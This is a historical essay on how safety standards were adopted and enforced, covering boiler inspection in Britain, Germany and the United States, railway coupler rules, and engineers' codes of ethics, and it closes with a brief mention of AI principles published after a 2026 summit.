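Local electrical inspectors gave the UL label much of its force. Several competing sets of wiring rules were in use before insurers, engineers and others agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897. The NFPA has sponsored the code since 1911. It covers how electricians install wires and equipment, and it leaves the approval of equipment to the local authority. A city inspector could see whether an electrician had chosen the right size of wire. He could not test a fuse by overloading it or a door by burning it, but he could look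 for a UL label. If he rejected the installation, the owner might have to replace the equipment before the power company would connect the building.

### The German boiler associations

In Germany, owners' associations like the one in Manchester came to do the state's inspections. Prussia had issued an order on installing boilers in 1831, according to a chapter digitised by EconBiz. Prussia introduced compulsory checks in 1856, but these were largely inadequate, according to TÜV NORD's *A brief history of the steam engine*. TÜV NORD is an inspection company descended from those associations, so it is not a neutral judge of the state inspectors.

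A boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim in January 1865. A year later, 20 owners in the state of Baden founded a society to inspect and insure boilers, following the British example. From 1871, members of such associations were exempt from state inspection, according to Wikipedia's *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, though the German states made their own detailed rules. By about 1900, 28 associations with 273 engineers looked after 89,000 boilers, according to TÜV NORD's *From DÜV to TÜV*. That is about 326 boilers per engineer.

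The states saved money by handing over the work, and firms kept officials off their premises, as the website Meile der Innovationen notes. The government still set the terms. A full set of them is in the Gesetzblatt für das Herzogtum Oldenburg's *Bekanntmachung des Staatsministeriums, betreffend die Genehmigung und Untersuchung von Dampfkesseln* (1910), the boiler rules of a small north German state. These were the normal intervals between checks:

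| Check | Fixed boilers | Movable boilers | Ships' boilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| External, normally with the boiler running | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Internal | 4 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Water pressure | 8 years | 6 years | 6 years |

The external check covered the pumps, gauges, valves and furnace. The inspector also had to find out whether the boiler attendant knew how to use the safety devices and what to do in an emergency. For the internal check, the owner had to cool and clean the boiler and, if necessary, take down the brickwork. The inspector could add a water-pressure test whenever he thought it useful, and had to add one if he could not see enough of the boiler.

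Under the rules, the inspector's response depended on how dangerous a fault was. If damage was harmless so far but needed watching, he could come back early. If a defect might become dangerous, he set a deadline for repairing it. If the danger was immediate, he had to forbid the owner to run the boiler, a power the Manchester inspectors did not have. He also had to notify the local authority, which had to make sure the boiler stayed off until it passed another inspection.

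Oldenburg could withdraw an association's authority at any time. Each association had to send the state a yearly file on its members' boilers and report at once when a member joined or left. Owners could normally move a boiler from state to association inspection only on 1 January, after giving notice, which made it harder to escape a state inspector during a dispute. Fees for state inspections went to the treasury. But association engineers worked for organisations of boiler owners, so effective oversight depended largely on whether officials read the files and were willing to withdraw an association's authority.

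The associations later began inspecting lifts, electrical installations and motor vehicles. The Nazi government brought them under central control in 1936 and renamed them Technische Überwachungsvereine, or TÜV, according to TÜV Rheinland. TÜV NORD dates the new name to 1938.

### From the maker's stamp to the operating permit

American boiler inspection also combined private inspectors with state powers, but it began in the factory. In a state that had adopted the ASME code and accepted National Board registration, a new boiler went through roughly these stages:

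| Stage | Who checked | What they looked at | What happened if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | The maker and an authorised inspector | Plate markings, dimensions, joints and workmanship | The maker corrected the fault or scrapped the part |
| Final test | The authorised inspector | Leaks and distortion at one and a half times the maximum working pressure | The maker could not apply the code stamp |
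| Registration | The National Board | The maker's report on the boiler, which the inspector also signed | The boiler had no National Board number, and another state might refuse it |
| Installation | A state or insurance inspector | The stamp, valves, gauges, pipes and setting | The state withheld the operating permit |
| Use | A state or insurance inspector | Corrosion, cracks, scale and safety devices | The owner had to repair the boiler, lower the pressure or shut it down |

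The authorised inspector at the factory worked for a state or an insurer, not for the boiler's maker, although the maker usually paid his employer for the service. He also needed a commission from the National Board, so approving bad boilers could end his career. A different inspector might later examine the same boiler in use, which provided another check on his work.

The stamp recorded the boiler's condition when it left the factory, so the state needed periodic inspections to know whether it was still safe. The maker's report helped inspectors work out how much metal a plate had lost, because it gave the original thickness. Without such a report, a Manchester inspector in the 1860s might have had to drill a hole or guess.

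### Did inspected boilers explode less often?

In an 1863 letter, Fairbairn gave one of the few early accident figures for inspected boilers. He wrote that the Manchester association had looked after an average of about 1,600 boilers over eight years and had seen three accidents, which killed two people. That is about one accident a year for every 4,300 boilers.

Comparing this with the rest of the country requires the total number of boilers. Nobody had counted them, but a common round figure at the time was 100,000. Fletcher's 50 explosions a year would then mean one for every 2,000 boilers, about twice the association's rate. If the association's boilers had been no safer than the national average, it should have had about six accidents in the eight years, but it would have had three or fewer about one time in eight by chance alone. The result is therefore encouraging but far from conclusive.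 The comparison also relies on a guess about the total and on Fletcher's figure, which came more than a decade after Fairbairn's.

Owners who paid for voluntary inspection were probably more careful than those who did not, and they may have bought better boilers and hired better attendants. A lower explosion rate among members would partly reflect these differences rather than the inspections. Comparing the same owners before and after they joined would help, but the association had no earlier records of their boilers.

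The causes of explosions give a rough idea of how many an inspector could have prevented. Marten classified 219 British explosions from about 1866 to 1870, which killed 315 people.

| Type of fault | Explosions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Construction or repair | 95 | 43% |
| Detectable only by periodic examination | 62 | 28% |
| Preventable by a careful attendant | 54 | 25% |
| External or uncertain | 8 | 4% |

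He claimed that periodic examination would have detected nearly all of the faults in the first three rows. This is too optimistic for the third row, because an attendant could overload a safety valve or let the water run low the day after an inspector left. The first two rows make up 72% of the explosions. Good inspection of every boiler could therefore plausibly have prevented something like a quarter to three quarters of the explosions, depending on whether inspectors recognised weak designs and owners followed their advice.

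The death counts also differ. The Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* gives 617 deaths from 1864 to 1874, or about 56 a year, while Marten's figures average about 79. Marten included ships, locomotives and household boilers, and the other count may have left some of these out. The counts also depend on how an explosion is defined. The Gesetzblatt für das Herzogtum Oldenburg defined it as a tear large enough for escaping steam and water to suddenly equalise the pressure inside and outside the boiler. A compiler who also counted burst tubes and serious leaks would get a higher number for the same boilers.

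TÜV NORD writes that accidents in Germany declined rapidly once the associations began work, and Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* says the Mannheim society's success led to the end of state inspections. Neither gives accident rates. DW's *150 years of keeping Germans safe* reports that explosions continued to destroy factories after the first association opened, including one that killed many workers at Eschweiler in 1881. The accident rate could still have fallen, since industry was using more and more boilers.

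### American explosions before and after the boiler code

In its history of the code, ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code "outstanding" but gives no figures. Histories of the code often say that at least 10,000 boilers exploded in North America between 1870 and 1910, and that the rate had reached 1,300 to 1,400 a year by 1910. The first figure averages only about 250 a year, so either explosions increased enormously towards the end of the period or, more likely, the later count included many smaller failures. A fall measured from 1,400 would look much larger than one measured from a stricter count.

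Major boiler explosions became rare in the United States over the twentieth century. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the code and the inspectors, because boilers were changing at the same time. Brennan lists many of the changes in a history of the National Board. Steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900. In the 1930s, makers introduced welded drums, which had no riveted seams to leak or crack, and began to X-ray the welds. Reliable controls that shut off the fuel when the flame went out arrived in the same decade. Many factories also replaced their steam engines with electric motors, so fewer people worked beside a boiler.

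The code also contributed to these improvements, because committees had to write rules for welding before makers could stamp welded boilers. But better steel and cheap electricity would have prevented some explosions even without the code.

States adopted the code at different times, which offers a way to separate these causes. If explosions per boiler fell faster in Massachusetts after 1908 and in Ohio after 1911 than in similar states without boiler laws, new technology would be a poor explanation, since makers sold boilers in all of them. The comparison would need a single definition of an explosion and the number of working boilers in each state, but states without boiler laws had the least reason to keep such records.

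## What made companies comply

Even undisputed safety standards cost money to follow. A boiler owner had to stop work for an inspection, and a railway had to replace equipment that still worked. Insurers, courts, customers, other firms and legislators could each give a company a reason to comply. The strength of that reason depended largely on who would bear the cost of an accident.

### When an inspection pays the insurer

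In a hypothetical case, a boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would cause $50,000 in losses. The expected loss is $50 a year. An inspection that halves the chance saves $25 on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs $15. An insurer that covered the whole loss would pay for the inspection even if no law required it.

Now suppose that the policy covers only $20,000, because the other $30,000 would fall on neighbours whom nobody compensates. The same inspection saves the insurer $10 and costs $15, so an insurer that looks only at claims will not send anyone. In general, the inspection pays the insurer if

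*c* < *r* × *p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the inspection, *p* is the yearly chance of an explosion, *r* is the share of that chance that the inspection removes, and *L* is the loss that the policy covers. Here *L* has to exceed $30,000.

Liability law can raise *L*. If the neighbours could win more than $10,000 from the owner, and the owner insured against their claims, the insurer would want the inspection. Liability doesn't work if the owner has too little money to be worth suing and has no insurance, which was common among steamboat owners. A legislature can then require the inspection directly. But legislators can miscalculate. In this example, a $30 inspection would be a waste no matter who bore the loss.

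Boiler insurers did inspect, so the losses they covered must often have been large enough to justify the cost, or owners must have valued the visits for other reasons. The Engineer, a British trade paper, wrote in February 1887 that periodic inspections were the greatest advantage of boiler insurance. Insurers of other risks, including AI, would likewise have less reason to inspect if most of the harm would fall on people outside the policy.

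### Liability when accidents were cheap

For most of the nineteenth century, American employers paid little for the accidents that killed their workers. Courts usually rejected a claim if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow employee had caused the accident, or that the worker was partly at fault. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* cites surveys from around 1900 which found that only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received any compensation, and that the average payment was about half a year's wages.

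Congress limited these defences for interstate railways in 1908, and the cost to a railway of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. New York passed the first state workmen's compensation law in 1910, and 44 states passed such laws between 1911 and 1921. Under these laws, injured workers received payments at fixed rates, whether or not the employer had been negligent. Large firms responded by putting guards on machines and setting up safety departments, and in 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share information.

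In the steel industry, the death rate fell by about two thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39, and the injury rate by nearly three quarters. Aldrich attributes much of the general improvement to the higher cost of accidents, but also credits electric power and lower staff turnover. Small firms' experience supports his view that cost mattered. The compensation laws had little effect on them because they paid much the same insurance premium however many accidents they had, so a safer workshop saved them little. Small firms also had fewer engineers to spare for safety work, so premiums may not explain the whole difference between small and large firms.

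### Buyers, sellers and steel rails

A large customer could require a standard in its contracts. In 1878 Charles Dudley, a chemist at the Pennsylvania Railroad, reported that softer steel made longer-lasting rails, and he proposed a specification for the rails the company bought. The steel makers disputed his findings and resented a customer telling them how to make steel. The railroad could refuse a delivery, but when rails were scarce the mill could sell the refused rails to someone else.

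Dudley later became president of ASTM, which put makers and buyers on the same committees. Its rail specification, first issued in 1901, set limits on the steel's chemical composition and included a drop test, which checked whether a short piece of rail broke under a heavy falling weight. One point they bargained over was how much of each steel ingot to discard. Flaws tend to collect at the top, so railways wanted the mills to cut off more, while the mills wanted to keep the steel.

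Railways had good reason to bargain hard because they paid to replace worn and broken rails. But a specification could only cover defects that people knew how to test for. In 1911 a rail broke under a passenger train at Manchester, New York, and the wreck killed more than two dozen people. Investigators found cracks that had grown inside the steel, where neither a visual inspection nor a drop test on another piece would have shown them. As with the Brockton boiler, the people writing the rules had to learn about the defect before they could address it.

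### The coupler standard of 1887

The trainmen injured by bad couplers had much less bargaining power than rail buyers. Most American freight cars in the 1880s used the link-and-pin coupler. To join two cars, a trainman stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into place and dropped a pin through it. This often crushed fingers and hands. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, and that coupling accounted for 44% of the casualties.

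Eli Janney, a shop clerk in Virginia, patented a safer coupler in 1873. It worked like two hands with hooked fingers that locked together when the cars met. According to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, a Midwestern railway tested it in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars within four years, but kept the link and pin on its 5,000 freight cars. The Pennsylvania Railroad made the same choice in 1876.

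Passenger cars rarely left their own railway, so a company could change their couplers without asking anyone else. ASME points out that passengers also complained and sued after accidents. By 1875, 574 railroads were using another improved coupler, the Miller hook, on passenger trains. Freight cars travelled between companies' lines, and the people most at risk from their couplers were workers who seldom won compensation.

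The Master Car Builders' Association, whose members managed the railways' cars, tested 42 couplers at Buffalo in September 1885 and chose 12 for trials in service. In June 1886 its committee told the association's convention that it doubted any automatic coupler was ready for use, according to Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers*. A railway that changed alone would put its trainmen in more danger, because other companies would still have different couplers. The committee advised railways to keep the old coupler for now.

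A year later the association adopted Janney's type as its standard. It fixed the main dimensions and the outline of the surfaces that had to meet, known as the contour line, and left each maker to design the lock and the hinge (Hibberd, 1903, *Automatic Couplers*). By 1903 there were about 80 versions, and any of them would couple with any other. The standard therefore served as both a compatibility standard, like those for screw threads, and a safety rule.

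Adopting the standard was voluntary, and by 1888 railways had put safety couplers on less than a tenth of their nearly one million freight cars. That year the firm that made Janney's coupler gave up part of its patent rights so that competitors could make compatible couplers without paying a fee. Invention & Technology reports that this did little to speed up adoption, so licence fees were probably not the main obstacle.

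Part of the obstacle was that a railway changing early would pay at once but get most of the benefit only after others changed too. Janney's coupler could also take the old link and pin, but then a man had to go between the cars again. To avoid that, both cars at a joint needed the new type. If a share *q* of the cars have it and trains are made up at random, both cars have it at only *q*² of the joints, or one in a hundred when a tenth of the cars have it. A company could do somewhat better by keeping its new cars together.

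Compliance also depended on who paid for the injuries. At $200 a death, the 310 trainmen killed while coupling cars in 1893 would have cost the railways $62,000. Braking was even deadlier, because brakemen climbed along the tops of moving cars to turn the brakes by hand. If the ratio of braking deaths to coupling deaths was the same as in 1889, the two together would have cost about $180,000 a year. Railway lobbyists claimed that couplers and air brakes would cost $25 million to $30 million. At an assumed rate of 5%, interest on the lower figure would be $1.25 million a year.

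Injury payments and the faster work that the new equipment allowed would narrow this gap. At the post-1908 cost of $2,000 a death, the same deaths would have come to nearly $1.8 million a year. The equipment could not have prevented all of them, but the investment would have looked much more attractive.

### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

Some states had tried to force the change. Massachusetts passed a coupler law in 1884. Its railroad commissioners approved several designs, and railways had fitted 5,000 of the approved couplers by 1888. New York required an approved safety coupler on every car built after 1 July 1886, only weeks after the car builders' committee had said it doubted any was ready. McDonald writes that the states' conflicting requirements helped push the association to develop its standard.

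State railroad commissioners asked for federal action in 1888. President Benjamin Harrison asked Congress to act the following year, saying that trainmen faced a danger "as great as that of a soldier in time of war". He repeated his request in 1890 and 1891, and both main parties backed a law in their 1892 platforms, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *President Benjamin Harrison (1889-1893)*. Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893.

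From 1 January 1898, the U.S. Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* banned cars in interstate traffic unless they coupled automatically on impact and workers could uncouple them without going between the ends. The act did not name the Master Car Builders' coupler, but any railway that exchanged cars with its neighbours had good reason to choose a coupler that fitted theirs, so railways used the voluntary standard's design to meet the legal deadline.

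The act used several kinds of pressure:

- A railway had to pay $100 for each violation. By the lobbyists' own estimate, couplers and brakes would cost about $25 to $30 per freight car, so a single fine would exceed the cost of equipping a car.
- A railway that had fitted enough train brakes could refuse cars from other lines if their brakes would not work with its own.
- An injured worker no longer lost his case merely because he had gone on working after learning that the equipment was illegal.

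Congress let the industry set one technical standard itself, the height of drawbars, which are the bars that carry the couplers. Couplers will not engage if one is much higher than the other. The American Railway Association had 90 days to choose a height, or the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, would choose one. The association proposed a standard, and the ICC adopted it on 6 June 1893. For ordinary track, the drawbar had to be between 31.5 and 34.5 inches above the rails, according to a later Supreme Court opinion on Justia. From July 1895, railways could not use freight cars outside this range in interstate traffic.

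The ICC extended the deadline for automatic couplers twice. By January 1898 railways had put them on only about 61% of the cars that Hibberd counted. The ICC had already given the companies that asked two more years, on condition that they report on their equipment every six months (Monthly Catalog, *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*). A second order moved the deadline back another seven months, to 1 August 1900 (Monthly Catalog, *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*). Some leading companies expected to keep using links and pins in awkward situations even after that, such as when pushing cars onto ferries, according to The Daily Railway Age's *Links and Pins Still With Us* (1900).

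Congress closed some loopholes in 1903 by extending the rules to all cars on railways that carried interstate traffic. After a 1908 Supreme Court ruling, a railway whose equipment broke the rules could no longer escape liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care to maintain the equipment.

### Coupling casualties before and after the act

McDonald reproduces yearly figures from a trade magazine, the *Railway Age Gazette*. The rates in the last two columns are casualties divided by the number of trainmen.

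| Year | Trainmen | Killed while coupling | Injured while coupling | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1895 | 157,731 | 189 | 6,077 | 1.20 | 38.5 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
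| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Between 1893 and 1908, the injury rate fell by 77% and the death rate by 59%. The law was not the only cause. Both rates dropped sharply in 1894, long before the deadline, when a depression had reduced traffic and railways employed fewer trainmen. Aldrich also notes that railways had begun installing the equipment after 1888 partly because it raised their productivity.

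The change around the final deadline is better evidence. From 1899 to 1901 the injury rate fell by 60%, even though the railways were hiring and traffic was growing. The *q*² rule helps to explain why so much of the benefit came late. In mid-1898 about 70% of cars had automatic couplers, so if cars were joined at random, only about half of the joints would have had them on both sides. By mid-1901 about 98% of freight cars had them, which raises the estimate to 96% of joints. If the injury rate had reached its 1901 level by the original deadline, trainmen would have suffered several thousand fewer injuries, but it is unclear whether the foundries could have made enough couplers in time.

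The committee's 1886 warning proved too pessimistic, at least once adoption was well under way. In 1897, when about half the cars had automatic couplers, trainmen were less likely to be hurt than in 1893. But the injury rate rose slightly between 1894 and 1896, so the mixture of equipment may have caused some harm that other improvements later hid.

The death rate is harder to interpret. By 1904 it was slightly higher than in 1899. The *Railway Age Gazette* suspected that railways had started reporting accidents more fully. Poor maintenance may also have contributed. The ICC reported in 1904 that a fifth of the country's cars had defective couplers.

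British railways offer a rough comparison, since they had no such law. A bill to give the government power to require automatic couplers failed in 1899. Aldrich gives coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen in both countries:

| Year | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1.73 | 0.94 |
| 1895 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 1901 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The American rate fell by 55% and the British rate by 21%, and the couplers are the obvious candidate to explain the difference. But the law only made American trainmen about as safe as British trainmen already were with older equipment. Hibberd explains that British cars had side buffers and a different coupling, which many British engineers saw no need to replace. The United States had more to gain partly because its original device was so bad.

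### Free riders and the threat of a law

In economics, a free rider is someone who shares in a benefit without helping to pay for it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten railways can each spend $100 on safety equipment, and that each $100 spent earns every one of the ten $30 worth of public trust. If they all spend, each receives $300 of benefit for $100. But a railway deciding alone gets back only $30 of its own $100, so it does better by letting the other nine pay. Since all ten can reason this way, none may spend anything. A fine of more than $70 for refusing would make spending the better choice for each railway.

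This argument applies only partly to automatic couplers. Trainmen bore much of the harm from late adoption, so every railway had a reason to hold back. But no railway could gain by refusing forever, because once nearly all other cars had automatic couplers, its own cars would cause delays at every junction. Much of the problem was that each company was waiting for the others, so a common deadline was useful in itself, and the fines made it credible.

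Without a law, the railways might have enforced the standard by refusing each other's cars. In 1888 a railway that tried this would have turned away more than nine tenths of the country's freight cars. A boycott works much better when most firms already comply, but that is also when there is the least need for one.

A common argument is that industries regulate themselves best when the government is ready to step in. The drawbar rule supports this, since the industry agreed on a height within about three months when the ICC would otherwise have chosen one. The threat of coupler laws also helped persuade the association to write the 1887 standard, but it did not get many railways to buy couplers. A general threat has its own free-rider problem. A railway with 1% of the country's cars could hardly affect whether Congress passed a law, so it had little reason to spend money to prevent one. The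 fines did give each railway a reason to follow the standard.

Railways also cooperated without a threat from government, and *Interchanging Parts* (Glock, 2024) describes several cases. Southern railways moved the rails on 13,000 miles of track over two days in 1886 to match the gauge of the northern lines. The Master Car Builders' Association set rules for inspecting cars at junctions, where inspectors recorded damage on "defect cards" so that no railway had to pay for damage another had caused. Each company gained from joining in, and the railways themselves might have lost most from a failure to agree. These cases are therefore only weak evidence that the same companies would have paid to protect trainmen.

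A government's willingness to act was not enough to make companies comply. According to Invention & Technology, none of the state laws on railway couplers in the 1880s was effective. A state could do little about cars from elsewhere, and Massachusetts and New York passed their laws before the industry agreed on a coupler that would work across state lines. The federal law came six years after that agreement and applied to nearly all the railways that exchanged cars.

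A more recent objection is that rules matter less than ordinary business incentives. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, argues that additional safety rules have had relatively little effect on American railways since Congress relaxed economic controls on them in 1980. It says the old controls had made track and equipment less safe by discouraging spending on maintenance. This is plausible for broken track, because a derailment destroys the railway's own property, but less convincing for the couplers of 1893, when a crushed hand cost the company very little. Studies of chemical companies have since tested more directly whether firms in a voluntary safety programme do better than those outside it.

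## Engineers' codes of ethics and licences

Fines, lawsuits and insurance premiums put pressure on companies, but their engineers were often the first to know about a danger. Engineering societies tried to influence these engineers with codes of ethics, which set out how they ought to behave. It is much harder to check whether an engineer has followed a code of ethics than to measure a boiler plate against a technical standard.

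### The first American codes

In 1906 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE) voted to write a code based on a speech by its president, Schuyler Wheeler. It adopted the code on 8 March 1912, and ASME adopted it with minor changes in 1914. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted a different code on 2 September 1914. By 1915 every major American engineering society had a code, according to *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992), which reprints the texts.

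The AIEE code made protecting the interests of a client or employer the engineer's "first professional obligation". An engineer who found a dangerous defect had to tell the client or employer and make every effort to remedy it. The code did not mention telling anyone else. It also ruled out technical criticism in the public press, so an engineer whose warnings failed could raise them only before engineering societies or in technical journals. If the whole enterprise turned out to be questionable, he was supposed to leave it.

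The ASCE code was much shorter, with six rules. One required a member to act for clients as a "faithful agent or trustee". The others mostly limited competition between engineers, for example by forbidding them to undercut a colleague's fee or advertise in boastful language. None of the six dealt with danger to the public.

According to *Electrical Engineers' Code of Principles*, a newspaper report from March 1912, the six men who drafted the AIEE code were Wheeler, president of the Crocker-Wheeler company; an engineer from General Electric; an engineer from a New York transit company; two consulting engineers; and an army officer.

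### Independence and loyalty to the employer

In *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), the historian Edwin Layton argued that engineers had divided loyalties because they wanted the independence of doctors and lawyers but mostly worked for companies, where a successful engineer usually became a manager. Business-minded members therefore had a strong position in the engineering societies. Reformers wanted the profession to put the public first, but in Layton's account they had largely lost by the end of the 1920s.

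Engineers' independence from their employers varied by field. The National Research Council's *Engineering in Society* (1985), which draws on Layton, gives the example of John Jervis, a nineteenth-century civil engineer who advised on New York's Croton Aqueduct. When the commissioners wanted a different mortar from the one he had specified, he said he would withdraw, and they gave way. Jervis was a consultant with a national reputation and could risk leaving. Many mining engineers worked for one company for years, often as managers, and saw loyalty to it as part of being a professional. The electrical engineers set high technical standards for membership but also admitted business leaders to their society.

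In 1912 ASME proposed a single code of ethics for mechanical, civil and electrical engineers. According to the encyclopedia article *Engineering Ethics*, which cites Layton, the plan failed because of differences between the disciplines and their relationships to business.

Layton's account explains a good deal, though Kline (2008) notes in *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies* that later historians have revised and extended it. One difficulty, which Luegenbiehl and Davis point out, is that the first codes seem to have suited independent consultants with many clients better than company employees. A consultant also had an honest reason to promise loyalty, because a client needed to know he was not taking commissions from a supplier.

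### Putting the public first

In 1924 the American Association of Engineers, which hoped to unite the profession, adopted a code that made the public welfare "paramount to all other obligations". It had little influence on the older societies, and the electrical engineers left their own code essentially unchanged until 1950, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*. In 1947 all eight major engineering organisations adopted or endorsed a shared code, but several also kept their own.

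Engineers' codes of ethics once asked for "due regard" or "proper regard" for the public. In the mid-1970s, almost all the societies made it their first rule that engineers must "hold paramount" public safety, health and welfare, according to the encyclopedia article *Engineering Ethics*. Some codes also widened the list of people engineers must warn. For example, members of the International Society of Automation must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if someone disregards public safety, according to NCEES's *U.S. Codes of Ethics* (2019).

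The new wording did not remove the conflict Layton described. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared cold weather would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed. After NASA objected, Lund's boss told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund approved the launch, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

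Luegenbiehl and Davis see a code as a contract between professionals, who can serve their shared ideals better by cooperating. A code could therefore be useful even if no one enforces it. A manager can replace one engineer who refuses to approve a dangerous design, but gains nothing if every replacement refuses too. Such refusals might prevent accidents without leaving a public record, so famous failures like *Challenger* probably make the codes look weaker than they are. But a code can work this way only if most engineers expect their colleagues to follow it even when it could cost them their jobs.

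### Expulsion and licences

An engineering society could expel a member who broke its code. In 1922 a joint committee proposed a short common code and a procedure for each society to interpret and administer it, according to the American Institute of Mining, Metallurgical, and Petroleum Engineers' *A Code of Ethics for Engineers* (1922). Seventy years later, Luegenbiehl and Davis still thought a society was unlikely to expel or even formally censure a member for breaking its code. An expelled engineer could usually keep working, because employers did not have to hire society members.

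Steam engineers, who ran boilers and engines, had more to lose. Congress had required them to hold licences on passenger steamers since 1852, and by the end of the nineteenth century some states and cities required licences in factories as well. Officials could revoke a licence for negligence. An owner who told a licensed engineer to tie down a safety valve was therefore asking him to risk his livelihood. If the engineer refused and lost his job, his replacement needed a licence too.

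The licence worked less well if the inspector never found out about the valve, and it did not stop the owner from dismissing the man who refused. Even in this trade, the Institute of Power Engineers' *Code of Ethics* lists fidelity to the employer first, though members must also help enforce the laws that govern their work.

States later began to license engineers who design structures and machines, starting with Wyoming in 1907. A licensed professional engineer usually has to sign the plans for a bridge or a public building. But many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, and most American engineers have no licence that could be revoked. *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society*, a campaigning page by Elden, quotes Spinden, who thought this exemption would change only if engineers changed their idea of what it means to be an engineer.

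A licence does not protect an engineer's job either. *Judges Versus Engineers* (Unger, 2003) describes David Monts, an experienced licensed engineer who lost his job after exposing safety risks and code violations that his superiors had ordered.

### The BART engineers

In the early 1970s the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART), a public body, was building an automated railway around San Francisco. Westinghouse had a $26 million contract for the train control system, and three BART employees thought the project was going badly.

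Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had been writing memos about it since April 1969. In one report he predicted that, with the whole railway running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer, complained about how BART and its contractors were supervising installation and testing. Managers did not act on either man's concerns and warned a third critic, the programmer Max Blankenzee, not to become a "troublemaker". This account comes from Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, which is based on more than 40 documents but no interviews with the participants.

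Late in 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who later told the press. According to Friedlander, who covered the case for an engineering magazine, Hjortsvang had thought publicity was the worst thing that could happen to their proposals. In February 1972 the board backed the managers by a large majority. BART then identified the three and dismissed them on 2 or 3 March, without giving written reasons.

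BART carried its first passengers that September. Three weeks later, a short circuit in the control system made a train speed up when it should have slowed. The train overran the Fremont station, injuring several people. Studies for the state legislature also confirmed the engineers' main criticisms.

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers already made public welfare paramount and required engineers to notify "the proper authority" of danger. The three had arguably done this by going to the board. Bruder, a licensed engineer, had asked the society's California branch for help before the dismissals. The branch investigated, supported the men and sent the state senate a report on the railway's engineering.

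The code also had a rule against criticising other engineers, and some of the branch's officers then used it to accuse the local chapter that had investigated BART of unethical conduct. The branch's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. But the branch soon dropped out of the affair, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the firms building the railway, according to Unger's encyclopedia article *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*. Anderson (1974), who had led the chapter's investigation, concluded in *Ethical professionals without support* that engineering societies as then organised "probably" could not protect members who followed their ethics.

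The three engineers sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the AIEE's successor, sent the court a brief. The IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten duty to protect the public, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for fulfilling that duty breaks the contract. The engineers were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely denying to managers that they had gone to Helix. Soon after the IEEE sent its brief, they settled for a reported total of $75,000, so the court never ruled on the IEEE's argument.

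American law gave them little other protection. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers from punishing workers for complaining about workplace hazards, but the danger at BART was mainly to passengers, and the act does not cover state or local public bodies. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* that employees could sue if their dismissal violated a clear public policy. The court accepted that a professional code could sometimes express such a policy, although the doctor who brought the case lost.

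In 1978 the IEEE set up a procedure for helping engineers whose careers had suffered because they followed its code. Its policy was that they "may be offered assistance" if the board thought it justified, according to IEEE's *Ethics and Ethical Support*. In a submission, ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, a campaigner complains that in the three major cases where the IEEE helped, the engineers had already lost their jobs.

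| Method | What is at stake for the engineer | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion from a society | Membership and reputation | Other engineers | The engineer can usually keep working |
| Loss of a state licence | The right to do licensed work | A public board or inspector | Many company engineers do not need a licence |
| Legal protection for reporting danger | Compensation or getting the job back | A court or government agency | Help may come years later, and the engineer may have to prove why the employer acted |

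Expulsion and the loss of a licence punish engineers who ignore a danger, but the BART engineers had reported one and needed protection. After BART dismissed them, they took one to two years to rebuild their careers. Even a strong law protecting them might not have prevented this, but it would have given BART's managers a reason to hesitate.

### The Dumfries House Principles for AI

In September 2026 King Charles III met leaders of the AI industry at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, then held confidential talks with the participants and published ten principles on 4 December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. Some of the principles are that AI must serve people and the environment, that it should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that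 caution at the frontier is common sense.

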